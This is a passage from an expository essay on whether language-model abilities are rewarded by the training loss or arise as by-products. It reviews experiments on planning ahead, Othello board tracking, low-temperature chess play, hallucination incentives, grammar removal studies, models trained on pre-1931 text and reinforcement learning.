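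## Whether training selects an ability or produces it as a by-product

So far, any ability that lowers the loss, even slightly, has counted as rewarded. But training could also leave a model with abilities that never lowered the loss. For example, a heart makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because they need to pump blood, and the noise is a by-product. If a model's ability is a by-product in this way, nobody trained the model for it even in the objective-level sense, which covers nearly every other ability.

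### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Elliott Sober drew this distinction for evolution in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), using a child's toy. *From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) describes the toy as a stack of four platforms with holes that get narrower towards the bottom. Balls of different sizes start at the top, and when the toy is shaken, only the smallest balls, which happen to be the green ones, reach the lowest level. They get through because of their size, since a small red ball would also pass and a large green one would not. In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size.

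*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) distinguishes selection of a trait from selection for it. There is selection of a trait if individuals with it are fitter on average than those without it. There is selection for the trait if having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better.

In a language model, training selected for an ability if the model has the ability because it lowered the loss. This is stricter than the objective-level sense, which requires only that the ability lowers the loss. An ability might lower the loss even though training would have produced it anyway for some other reason.

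Unlike the toy, training changes one network step by step instead of filtering a batch. Luque shows that selection doesn't need a filter in biology either. If a few birds settle on an island with plenty of food, those that digest it fastest will have the most descendants, so there is selection for fast digestion even if every bird breeds. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) describes gradient descent as cumulative selection acting on a network's parameters, and notes the objection that the changes aren't random because the gradient steers them. Neither difference matters here, because the distinction depends only on what caused what.

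### Traits that always occur together

When two traits occur together, it can be hard to say which one caused an organism to be selected. In *Against Darwinism*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the example of frogs, which snap at flies. Where frogs live, small black dots in the air are usually flies, so a frog that snaps at black dots eats as well as one that snaps at flies. Fodor asked what could make it true that evolution selected frogs for one behavior and not the other.

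The answer seems to depend on what would have happened if the dots had been airgun pellets. When a human breeder does the selecting, the breeder's purpose settles what is selected for. If Fodor's imaginary Granny picks zinnias for the price they fetch, she is selecting for price, even if the most expensive zinnias always have the most elaborate roots. But natural selection has no purposes, and Fodor thought that no general laws could settle the question in their place.

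Gradient descent has no purposes either. A model's developers do, but their purposes belong to the designer-intent sense and don't show what lowered the loss. Traits that occur together are also common in text. For example, the true answer to a question and the answer people usually give are the same most of the time.

In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, Sober (2010) replied that selection for a trait is a matter of cause and effect, and that experiments can separate causes. Fodor and his co-author Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini had themselves given the example of someone who gets tipsy on whisky with ice and wonders which ingredient is responsible. The drinker can find out by leaving out first the ice and then the whisky. Biologists can do the same with two genes that always occur together, by disabling each in turn. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accepted that scientists can do this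 but denied that natural selection, being mindless, can tell the traits apart. Sober answered that the experiments reveal causes that already operate in a mindless process.

That answer is convincing, since the toy has no mind either and still sorts by size. But it doesn't settle whether a frog's brain detects flies or merely dots. Replacing the flies with pellets would show that frogs live on flies, and so that evolution rewarded eating flies. To learn what the brain detects, one has to watch what the frog does when a pellet goes by. Likewise, knowing what the loss rewarded does not settle which rule a model learned, because any rule that predicted the training text well would have sufficed.

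One weight can contribute to many abilities, so the gradient alone doesn't show which ability the training rewarded. Finding out takes an experiment that separates the abilities. Such experiments are easier to do on language models than on frogs, because researchers can run the training again with one thing changed.

### An experiment on planning ahead

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind. Other researchers had found that a model's internal activity at one token often contains information about tokens several places ahead. This looks like planning, but it could have arisen in two ways.

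A language model calculates a series of vectors, called hidden states, at each token and can read them at later tokens through a mechanism called attention. The loss on a later token therefore depends partly on the calculations at earlier ones, and gradient descent adjusts those earlier calculations to lower it. A model could learn to calculate something at one token that is useful only later, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching. Under what they call the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model instead calculates only what helps predict the very next token, and the results happen to be useful later as well.

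To separate the two, they use what they call myopic training, which stops the loss on a later token from changing how the model computes earlier hidden states. The later token still reads those states, but the gradient calculation treats them as fixed numbers, so the loss on that token can improve only how the model reads them. If an ordinary model does better than a myopic one, the difference measures how much pre-caching helps.

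They first tried this on an artificial task that calls for planning. At each step n, a small network received a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which was either 0 or 1. It had to output

yₙ = zₙ · [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) · xₙ

The answer is the current number when the switch is 0, and a sum of sines of the previous ten numbers when it is 1. Calculating ten sines at once is hard for a network with only two layers, so it does much better if it calculates the sine of each number as the number arrives, even though that sine never helps with the answer at the same step.

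The table shows the error of both kinds of network for different probabilities p that the switch is 1. The errors are divided by p to make them comparable. A network that always output zero would score 1.26.

| p | Chance that a given sine is never needed | Error with ordinary training | Error with myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
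| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |

The ordinary networks learned the task, and the myopic ones hardly did. Wu and colleagues could also read the sine of the current number from the ordinary networks' first layer. In the last row, nine out of ten of those sines went unused, yet the occasional reward was enough to train the network to calculate them. Training clearly selected for planning ahead here.

The result for ordinary language was different. Wu and colleagues trained models with the same design as the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 4.6 million short passages of web text.

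| Model | Loss in nats |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowered the loss by 2.05 nats with ordinary training and by 1.93 nats with myopic training, which does not train the model to prepare for later tokens. The myopic model therefore got 94% of the ordinary model's benefit. Most of the useful information in its hidden states was there because it helped predict the next token.

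The researchers also tested whether preparing for later tokens made the ordinary model worse at predicting the next one. They trained another model that read its earlier hidden states from the ordinary one, so its own computation at each position only had to help predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, which is 0.02 nats lower than the ordinary model's. A model of this size apparently loses very little accuracy by preparing for later tokens.

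Larger models seem to do more pre-caching. Wu and colleagues took Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and trained them further, either normally or myopically. The gap in loss between the two kinds of training grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. But all the models had first been pretrained normally, so some of the gap may come from having to adjust to myopic training. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for planning, and 2.8 billion parameters is small by current standards. The trend makes it likely that pre-caching matters more in today's models, but it doesn't show how much.

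How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's internal activity contained about its later output. On text generated by a simple grammar, the activity contained information mainly about the next few tokens, but on a path-finding task that is easier to solve backwards from the goal, it contained a good deal about much later tokens.

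So we can test whether training rewarded planning ahead. For small models trained on ordinary text, it did so only slightly. Without the test, anyone who found information about future tokens inside GPT-2 might have concluded that training had selected for planning.

### Calculations that are useless where they occur

Myopic training blocks one way a model can come to calculate something that doesn't help predict the next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes another, called circuit sharing. A network uses the same weights at every position in a text. If a calculation is useful at some positions, training will strengthen the weights that perform it, and the network may then also perform it at positions where it isn't useful.

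Rofin and colleagues tested this on a model trained to predict legal moves in random games of Othello. Such models are known to keep track of the pieces on the board, although their training data contains only lists of moves. At any point in a game, many squares don't affect which moves are legal next. The researchers retrained the model from the same starting point and divided each update into the parts due to the immediate prediction, to later predictions that use the current hidden state, and to shared weights. They then measured how much each part had contributed to the model's record of each square.

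For squares that didn't matter to the next move, they found no clear contribution from the immediate prediction (the 95% confidence interval was −4.7 to 2.7 on their scale). Pre-caching contributed a little, between 0.6 and 3.1, and shared weights contributed between 2.9 and 9.9. The total was lower than for squares that did matter, which may explain why other researchers had found the model's picture of the board unreliable.

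The shared part is close to Sober's example of the thumping heart. Training selected for a record of a square in positions where the square mattered, and the model also kept the record in positions where it didn't. But this by-product is only a small one, a calculation made where it wasn't needed, and the model needed the same calculation elsewhere. It is not an example of a whole ability, such as translation, arising without ever lowering the loss.

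### Behaviour that the loss leaves open

The loss doesn't depend on what a model does in contexts that never occur in the training distribution, so experiments on training can't show that the loss rewarded any behavior there. The GPT-2 argument doesn't cover these contexts either. One model might continue such a context sensibly and another might produce gibberish, but the loss would have rewarded neither response. What a model does in these contexts depends on the rules it learned from other contexts, the design of the network, and chance variation in training.

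A model creates such contexts itself when it writes. In pretraining, the earlier tokens come from text that people wrote, but when the model generates a long answer, most of them are its own, and a small oddity in one sentence becomes part of the context for the next. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) studied this effect in models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. As the models wrote more, their probabilities became more spread out and the text got worse. The larger models accumulated this error about as fast as the smaller ones.

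Turning a model's probabilities into text requires a rule for picking each token, which the loss also doesn't specify. Developers commonly exclude the least likely tokens to keep the text from drifting, which improves it but makes it less varied. They also commonly set a temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay the same, and near 0 the software almost always picks the most likely token. Next-token training doesn't determine T, but the choice of T can greatly affect what a model appears able to do.

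### Chess models that outplay the players they imitate

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* how large the difference can be in chess. They trained three 50-million-parameter models on games from the website Lichess to predict the next character in the record of a game. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. The models never received the rules or a picture of the board.

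The researchers then rated each model over 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of strength. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, higher than any player whose games they had learned from. At a temperature of 1, neither model surpassed its players. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its players at any temperature.

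Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement as a kind of majority vote. Suppose each player finds the right move in some position 60% of the time and otherwise makes one of several mistakes, none of them more than 10% of the time. A model that has learned these probabilities plays the right move 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 and every time at a temperature near 0. Weak players make different mistakes, so a single mistake is rarely more common than the right move.

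They also proved that a temperature of 1 can't produce this effect in a simplified setting, where every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. A perfectly trained model's probabilities are then the average of the players' probabilities. Its expected result is therefore the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best player's.

The gain came from a minority of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points for some moves. This fits the idea that a weak player can play reasonably for most of a game and lose it with a single blunder. The model chose Stockfish's best move 29.6% of the time at the low temperature and 22.6% of the time at a temperature of 1.

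The third model's failure also partly fits the explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that players' choices varied less in the games of players rated up to 1500 than in the other two sets, so there was less for a vote to correct. But there were only three sets of games, and they differed in the players' strength as well as in how much their choices varied.

A literal vote can't be the full explanation. After about move 16, most positions in the data are unique, so the data shows only one player's move for each. The model has to treat new positions like similar ones it has seen, and the theory doesn't explain how it does that. The researchers say their results are evidence of models removing errors, not of new abstract reasoning.

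The loss did not reward these models for playing at 1500. A model that put nearly all its probability on the best move would have predicted weak players badly and had a higher loss, as would a model that always answered 408 in the arithmetic example. Some understanding of which moves are good does help to predict what people play, so the loss rewarded that understanding. Playing at 1500 is a by-product of it, and appeared when the researchers changed the temperature. Changing the temperature did not affect the loss, which is calculated from the model's probabilities before a move is picked.

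Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the voting explanation in a setting where they could control the mistakes. They invented a large collection of facts and simulated 100 experts, each of whom had a fifth of the facts right and gave random wrong answers for the rest. A GPT-2 model trained on the experts' writing got more than 80% of the facts right at a temperature of 0. The true answer to each question came up about 20 times among the 100 experts, while the wrong answers were spread over many possibilities.

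Real people often share the same misconceptions, and a majority vote repeats them. Abreu and colleagues found that a model can still do better than its sources if experts write mostly about what they know, because the most common answers on each subject are then the better-informed ones. They distinguish both cases from a third, in which a model combines what different experts know to answer questions unlike any in its training. Voting and finding the right expert are not enough to explain that ability.

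### False answers that the loss rewards

The researchers hoped to see chess strength, even though the loss did not reward it. With false answers, the loss rewards something no developer wants. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the standard training objective leads models to state plausible falsehoods. Its first example is the birthday of the lead researcher, Adam Tauman Kalai. Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the date three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

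Suppose a pretrained model has to complete the sentence "Adam Kalai was born on" without knowing the date. In the training text, a date nearly always follows such words, and almost nobody writes "I don't know". If each date is a single token and the model gives all 365 the same probability, its loss on the right one is ln 365, or 5.9 nats. If it reserves 90% of its probability for "I don't know" and divides the rest equally among the dates, its loss rises to 8.2 nats. Training therefore favours the model that offers a date. That model gives each date a probability of less than 0.3%, but the sentence it produces states one date as a fact and is almost certainly false.

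A low temperature helped in chess, but here it only makes the model repeat the same wrong date, because there is no majority of correct answers for it to pick out.

Kalai and colleagues generalise this by comparing writing an answer with the easier task of judging one. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are randomly chosen errors. One can use a language model to take the test by marking a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that

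error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − V/E − δ

where V/E is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones, which for birthdays is less than 1%. So a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones must write many false ones, unless δ is large.

The term δ measures a kind of miscalibration, the difference between how often the model writes statements above the probability threshold and how often such statements occur in the training text. If the two differ, scaling all those probabilities up or down together can lower the loss. Training therefore tends to make δ small, and a small δ makes the false answers unavoidable. This fits the finding that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

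The argument gives a rough minimum error rate for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new.

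Kalai and colleagues acknowledge limits to their argument. A model that matched error-free text exactly, as in the GPT-2 argument, would make no such errors, but it would need far more text than anyone could collect. It is also easy to build a program that never states a falsehood, by having it answer from a list and say "I don't know" to everything else, but such a program would predict text very badly. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the theory, adds that an earlier version of the bound gives no guarantee once the training text is large enough relative to the number of facts missing from it. The false answers therefore follow from the objective only when information is also scarce.

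Developers could correct the habit of guessing in later training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often rewards it again. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give "I don't know" no credit. A guess on such a test can raise the score but never lower it, so training a model to score well also trains it to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t sure, then giving 1 point for a correct answer and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is right with probability p then gains points on average by answering only if p is greater than t.

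One way to test whether training selects for guessing is to change the reward for guessing and see whether the guessing changes. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports such an experiment on difficult mathematics problems, in which models were trained with rewards that depend on how much risk of error is acceptable. As the required confidence rose, their rate of false answers fell quickly, and faster than that of a Qwen3 model trained with standard reinforcement learning. At the strictest setting the rate was zero, but a model can achieve that by declining to answer anything.

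The experiment shows that the reward affects how much a model guesses, so developers who reward only right answers are training models to guess, whether they mean to or not. It does not show how much of the guessing in other models comes from pretraining and how much from later training.

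## Whether abilities can go beyond what the training text contains

To find out whether a model can do something its training text never demonstrated, researchers change the text and keep the training method the same. The experiments on planning and guessing instead changed how the model was trained on the same text.

In a removal experiment, researchers take every example of an ability out of the training text, train a new model on the rest, and test it for the ability. Briakou and colleagues did this with small versions of PaLM, removing the translations they had found. Comparing the new model with one trained on the complete text shows how much the examples contributed. But the new model also has less text to learn from, so a careful experiment includes a third model, trained on text with the same amount removed at random.

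If the model without examples fails and the third model succeeds, the examples were necessary, at least for a model of that size. If the model without examples succeeds, the result is harder to interpret, because the search may have missed some examples, and text that contains no example can still help the model learn the ability. Oba and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, distinguish direct evidence for a grammar rule (text that uses the rule) from indirect evidence (text from which a learner has to infer the rule). A removal experiment takes out only the direct evidence, and the researchers have to decide which text counts as direct.

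### "A beautiful five days"

English speakers usually say "five beautiful days", but they also accept "a beautiful five days", even though "a" normally goes with a singular noun. For a removal experiment in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) chose this construction because it is rare. They found 2,448 examples in a collection of 11.5 million utterances containing about 100 million words, roughly as much language as a person might meet while growing up.

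They trained small models with and without those examples and tested them on 2,027 new phrases of this kind that human raters had found clearly acceptable. A model passed an item only if it scored the correct phrase above four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". The score was based on the probability the model gave the phrase, adjusted for how common its words are.

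Models trained on the full text passed about 70% of the items, and models trained without the examples passed 47%. Misra and Mahowald calculate that guessing would pass 6.25%, treating the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. But a model that scored all five versions at random would rank the correct one first 20% of the time, so 20% is a fairer baseline. The 47% score is still well above that. Models that only count runs of two or four words passed none of the items, so common word sequences can't explain the result.

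Examples that the search missed can't explain it either. A final check by hand showed that the search had found 17 of 18 cases, so a few probably remained in the text. To test how much models could learn from a few examples, the researchers replaced 300 of the examples with scrambled versions, such as "five beautiful a days", and left those in. Models trained on this text were hardly any better at the scrambled order than models that had never seen it.

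When the researchers scrambled all 2,448 examples in this way, the models passed 37% of the tests on the scrambled order. Models that saw no examples of the real construction still learned it better than this, so something else in ordinary English must support it.

To find out what, Misra and Mahowald removed other kinds of phrase as well and measured how probable the models then made the construction.

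| Also removed | Example | Utterances affected | Further effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" or a similar word before an adjective, a number and a plural noun | "the last five days" | 15,781 | Almost none |
| "A few", "a couple" or "a dozen" before a plural noun | "a few days" | 55,373 | Large |
| Those phrases, plus other plural quantities treated as singular | "six months is a long time" | 62,744 | Large |
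| Enough text to make "a" as common before numbers as before adjectives | "a beautiful day" | 571,874 | Large |
| The same amount of unrelated text, as a control | | 571,874 | Slight |

Removing such related phrases made the construction 36.5% less likely on average. "The last five days" contributed almost nothing, which is a little surprising because it has the same word order. Perhaps the models could learn that order elsewhere, but needed examples like "a few days" to learn that "a" can go with a plural.

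Removing the related phrases mattered much less when the examples of the construction itself stayed in the training text. Models trained on the half of the examples with the most varied adjectives and nouns did better on new phrases than models trained on the more repetitive half.

The experiment tested only whether the models recognised the correct form. It gives little information about whether they had learned what "a beautiful five days" means. A point of grammar is also much narrower than translation or programming.

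### Fifteen points of grammar

A result from one rare phrase might depend on which phrase was chosen. Patil and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, did the same for a wide range of English grammar, filtering out one construction at a time and training new models on the remaining text. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), a thesis that includes this work, gives the example of subjects modified by a prepositional phrase, as in "The key to the cabinets is missing." A model that has never seen such a sentence might match the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinets", and prefer "are".

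The filtering generally had little effect on the models' judgements of which sentences were grammatical. Patil and colleagues tested both transformers (the design behind today's large language models) and LSTMs (an older design). The transformers predicted text better, but the two did equally well on the grammar tests.

For some points of grammar, including the passive, the filters removed the construction only where it occurred with the words used in the test. The models still saw plenty of other passives, so those results show that a model can extend a construction to new words, but not that it can learn one without examples.

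The result also does not hold everywhere. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* that Oba and colleagues found only weak generalisation from indirect evidence, and that other researchers have found constructions for which such generalisation fails.

Patil and colleagues showed that indirect evidence must exist but not which sentences it consists of. Dai and colleagues looked for those sentences with influence functions, a way of estimating how a model would change if one training sentence had been missing. Retraining the model millions of times, once without each sentence, would be impossibly expensive. Influence functions use an approximation:

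f(θ₋ᵢ) − f(θ) ≈ (1/N) · qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here θ is the model's weights, θ₋ᵢ is the weights it would have had without sentence i, and N is the number of training sentences. f measures how badly the model does on the grammar test, gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on sentence i, and q is the gradient of f. H is a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. If we ignore H, the estimate is large when gᵢ and q point the same way, because then a training step that lowers the loss on the sentence also improves the model's grammar.

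H is far too large to calculate for a language model, so researchers also approximate it. This makes the estimates rough, and Dai and colleagues checked them by retraining. For each of 15 points of grammar, they set aside every sentence that counted as an example and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of a collection of Wikipedia text. They trained new models without those sentences and compared them with models trained without random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency.

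Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy further in all 15 cases, by 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The effect was also fairly specific, as removing the evidence for one grammatical pattern typically lowered accuracy on that pattern by 11.4 percentage points and on another by 0.3.

Many of these sentences met some but not all of the structural conditions in the researchers' definition of an example. They did so at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences. Overlap in vocabulary was slight. A somewhat looser definition would have counted some of these sentences as examples and removed them, leaving the models less to learn from.

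The largest drops came on grammar points that the models had not learned well to begin with. On one kind of question, they chose the right sentence of a pair only 31% of the time even when trained on the full text, so a large drop there is weak evidence of how a model learns grammar. The models were also small, with about 67 million parameters.

### Models trained on old text

Removing examples from the training text by searching for them requires knowing what they look like. Training only on old text avoids this problem for anything invented later, since a newspaper from 1920 can't contain a Python program. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. As a control, they trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same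 design and the same amount of computation.

Models trained on old text did far worse than modern ones on HumanEval, a set of Python problems that OpenAI wrote to test Codex, though they improved slowly with size. The prompt included a few Python functions as examples, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. All the correct programs from the models trained on old text were either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt.

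The most interesting success involved a shift cipher, like those that GPT-4 had trouble decoding. The prompt contained a function that encodes a message with a shift of 5, and asked for the function that decodes it. Talkie copied the first function and changed the plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but one changed character is weak evidence when a model has many attempts. The change also required only the idea that subtraction undoes addition, which is in any arithmetic book from before 1931.

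Talkie's training text had no Python, but its prompts included a handful of Python examples, which the model used to write its own. This is evidence that a model can acquire some few-shot learning ability without training on code, but that this ability is so far very limited on unfamiliar subjects.

Modern text can still slip into the training data, through documents with the wrong date or old books with modern introductions, although Levine and colleagues call such models free of contamination "by construction". They built a filter to catch this text but report that it was imperfect, since talkie learned about the New Deal, the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. The leak would matter a great deal for a claim that talkie had predicted the war, but it probably matters little for programming, because a modern preface is much more likely to mention Roosevelt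 than Python.

Other groups have trained models on even older text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several, with cutoffs from 1875 to 1930, by how well they predict text from before and after their cutoff. One of them, talkie, needed 1.14 bits per byte for the earlier text and 1.61 for the later, about 41% more. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a cutoff of 2023, the increase was 42%. A predictor that gave every byte value equal probability would need 8 bits per byte, so most of what talkie learned from old text still helped with newer text. As with OpenAI's figures, though, an average loss doesn't identify which abilities carried over.

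### Tracing answers back to the text

Researchers can also leave the text complete and study which parts of it a model's answer depends on. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using influence functions on two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million passages from the pretraining text by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions were simple and covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations.

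If a model answers by retrieving something it has read, the answer should appear in the training passages that most influenced its response. Ruis and colleagues found the answers to 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's in the 500 most influential passages. For the mathematical questions, they found the answer only twice for the smaller model, each time with the steps spread over separate passages, and never for the larger model.

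For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found the answer to at least one step in the 5 million passages, but the passages containing it ranked low. The passages that ranked high often explained a method. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 passages included one that showed how to calculate a slope, either as a formula or as computer code.

A passage that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. The factual questions mostly showed no such pattern, and neither did control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning. One would expect these results if the models had learned a general method from many passages.

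Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the training text, so they could have missed passages that mattered more. They also ignored later training and treated the network's attention mechanism as fixed. They think it unlikely that the models looked up such simple sums in rare documents, and that seems right.

The finding shows that models don't need to have seen the particular answer. People sometimes take it to show that models reason beyond their training data, but many of the influential passages contained similar arithmetic with other numbers. In the earlier addition example, this would mean that the text contained plenty of sums like 212 + 459, but either lacked 345 + 678 or included it and the model made little use of it. On all but the strictest version of the data-level view, developers trained these models to do arithmetic.

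Other tools search for matching words instead of influence. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a system from the Allen Institute for AI, finds the longest runs of words in a model's output that also occur in its trillions of tokens of training text. It uses an index to make the search fast, then ranks the documents that contain those runs.

Such a tool is very good at finding copied text but poor at finding looser similarities. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks the match, leaving only short fragments that thousands of other programs share. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. If renaming variables can hide a source, failing to find a match is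 weak evidence that a model learned an ability without examples. A match is not conclusive either, because a model could have produced the same words without that document.

Rogers and Luccioni's complaint that no method existed for this is no longer quite true. Influence functions give an estimate, and Dai and colleagues showed how to test it by removing the sentences and retraining. They could do this because their models were small and their training text was a few million sentences. Nobody can afford to retrain a leading commercial model hundreds of times, and outsiders still don't have its training text.

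When researchers have used the new methods to search the training text closely for a basis for an ability, they have usually found one, as Rogers and Luccioni suspected.

### What reinforcement learning can build on

All of this concerns pretraining, but later training can supply what the pretraining text lacked. *talkie-1930-coder*, a version of talkie trained further on 100,000 records of programs being repaired, solved an average of 20 out of 446 software-repair tasks. Reinforcement learning is a harder case than this ordinary learning from examples, because it gives the model problems and a reward for correct answers but no worked solutions. If a model then solves problems it couldn't solve before, it didn't get the solutions from a text.

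Many researchers doubt that reinforcement learning adds new abilities. They think it mainly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find, as Wang and Heckel's results suggested for one mathematics model. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the pretrained model solves a problem within 128 attempts and the further-trained model solves it on the first, the extra training made the model more likely to find a solution it could already produce.

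Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, studied the question with small models whose entire training they controlled. They generated arithmetic word problems and measured difficulty by the number of operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

In one experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length made the model more reliable, but didn't increase what it could solve in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on slightly harder problems, with 11 to 14 operations, did increase it, and the gain extended to problems with 15 to 20. Reinforcement learning on problems with 17 to 20 operations achieved little, because the model rarely solved one and so there was almost nothing to reward.

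A second experiment varied how much pretraining the model had on a particular subject. The same calculation can be about different subjects, such as animals in zoos or teachers in schools. The researchers pretrained models on problems of every length about one subject, but only on the simplest problems, with two operations, about another. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on problems of every length about both subjects.

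When context B made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining text, reinforcement learning failed to teach the model to solve the longer problems about it. When context B made up 1%, the model learned to solve even those with 20 operations, although it had never seen a long problem about context B with its solution, in pretraining or afterwards.

The pretraining text had 10 billion tokens, so even 1% of it is 100 million tokens, if the percentages are shares of tokens. No problem could be longer than 2,048 tokens, so that is at least 48,000 problems. By the same calculation, the smaller share that was not enough contained at least about 5,000 problems. Small models in Gu and colleagues' experiments also failed to learn something until it made up enough of the text.

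The 1% figure is not a general threshold, because the amount of text needed depended on the range of problems it covered. Making context B 0.1% of the pretraining text was too little when that text covered only the simplest problems. In another version of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the share at 0.1% but included problems of every length. Reinforcement learning then improved the model's results on context B even when it used only problems about context A.

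*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) looked more closely at what a model constructs. The researchers invented a puzzle with rules for replacing certain strings of letters with a single letter. For example, "ae" might become "c", and "bc" might become "a". They pretrained a model on long chains of random steps, each applying one rule forwards or backwards. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens.

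For the harder puzzles, a solution that applied one rule at a time was too long to fit. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest test puzzles in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve puzzles at those levels within 16 attempts. The researchers knew all the rules, so they could check every step, and they found that the model had begun to combine rules. For example, it would turn "bae" directly into "a", skipping the intermediate step "bc". No such combined steps had occurred in pretraining, and the reward did not specify any.

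But the pretraining text did contain the two steps one after the other, so "a" would sometimes have followed "bae" with only "bc" in between. Abdulsalam and colleagues tested how much this indirect evidence mattered by pretraining a model on text with as many reductions as before but fewer of them in a row. Far fewer shortcuts appeared during reinforcement learning. The experiment was well controlled, since the model got about the same amount of practice on single reductions.

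They obtained a similar result with Qwen3-4B, a model pretrained on ordinary text, using puzzles about simplifying logical circuits. After reinforcement learning, it correctly applied one kind of shortcut in 7 of 9 test circuits, although no puzzle in its training had demonstrated or required it. Before reinforcement learning, it had used no shortcut that it hadn't been shown. The researchers disguised the symbols so that the model couldn't simply recall the laws of logic, but its pretraining text must have contained those laws many times, so this result is less clear evidence of a new ability than the letter puzzles are.

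There is a mathematical reason to expect limits. A model rewarded only for a correct final answer learns nothing from a problem until it solves it. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time. If the steps are independent, one attempt in ten billion will succeed, and each further step makes success ten times rarer. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, going significantly beyond the pretrained model can take a number of rewarded attempts that grows exponentially. Zhang and colleagues' models avoided this problem by practising on problems that were only slightly too hard.

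Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only strengthens them depends on how often the pretrained model can already produce a whole solution and whether it can carry out each step separately. If it can already produce the whole solution, reinforcement learning makes that solution more frequent. If it can only carry out the separate steps, the difficulty is combining them. If it can do neither, it must first acquire the missing steps. This fits the controlled experiments well and suggests that o1's long reasoning probably mixed solutions the pretrained model could already find with others it could assemble only with practice.

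### Absent as examples, present as support

A successful removal experiment shows that a model can learn an ability without examples of it. The remaining text may still contain something relevant, and it did in the cases where researchers looked further. Models trained without "a beautiful five days" still had "a few days" in their training text, and they did worse when that was missing too.

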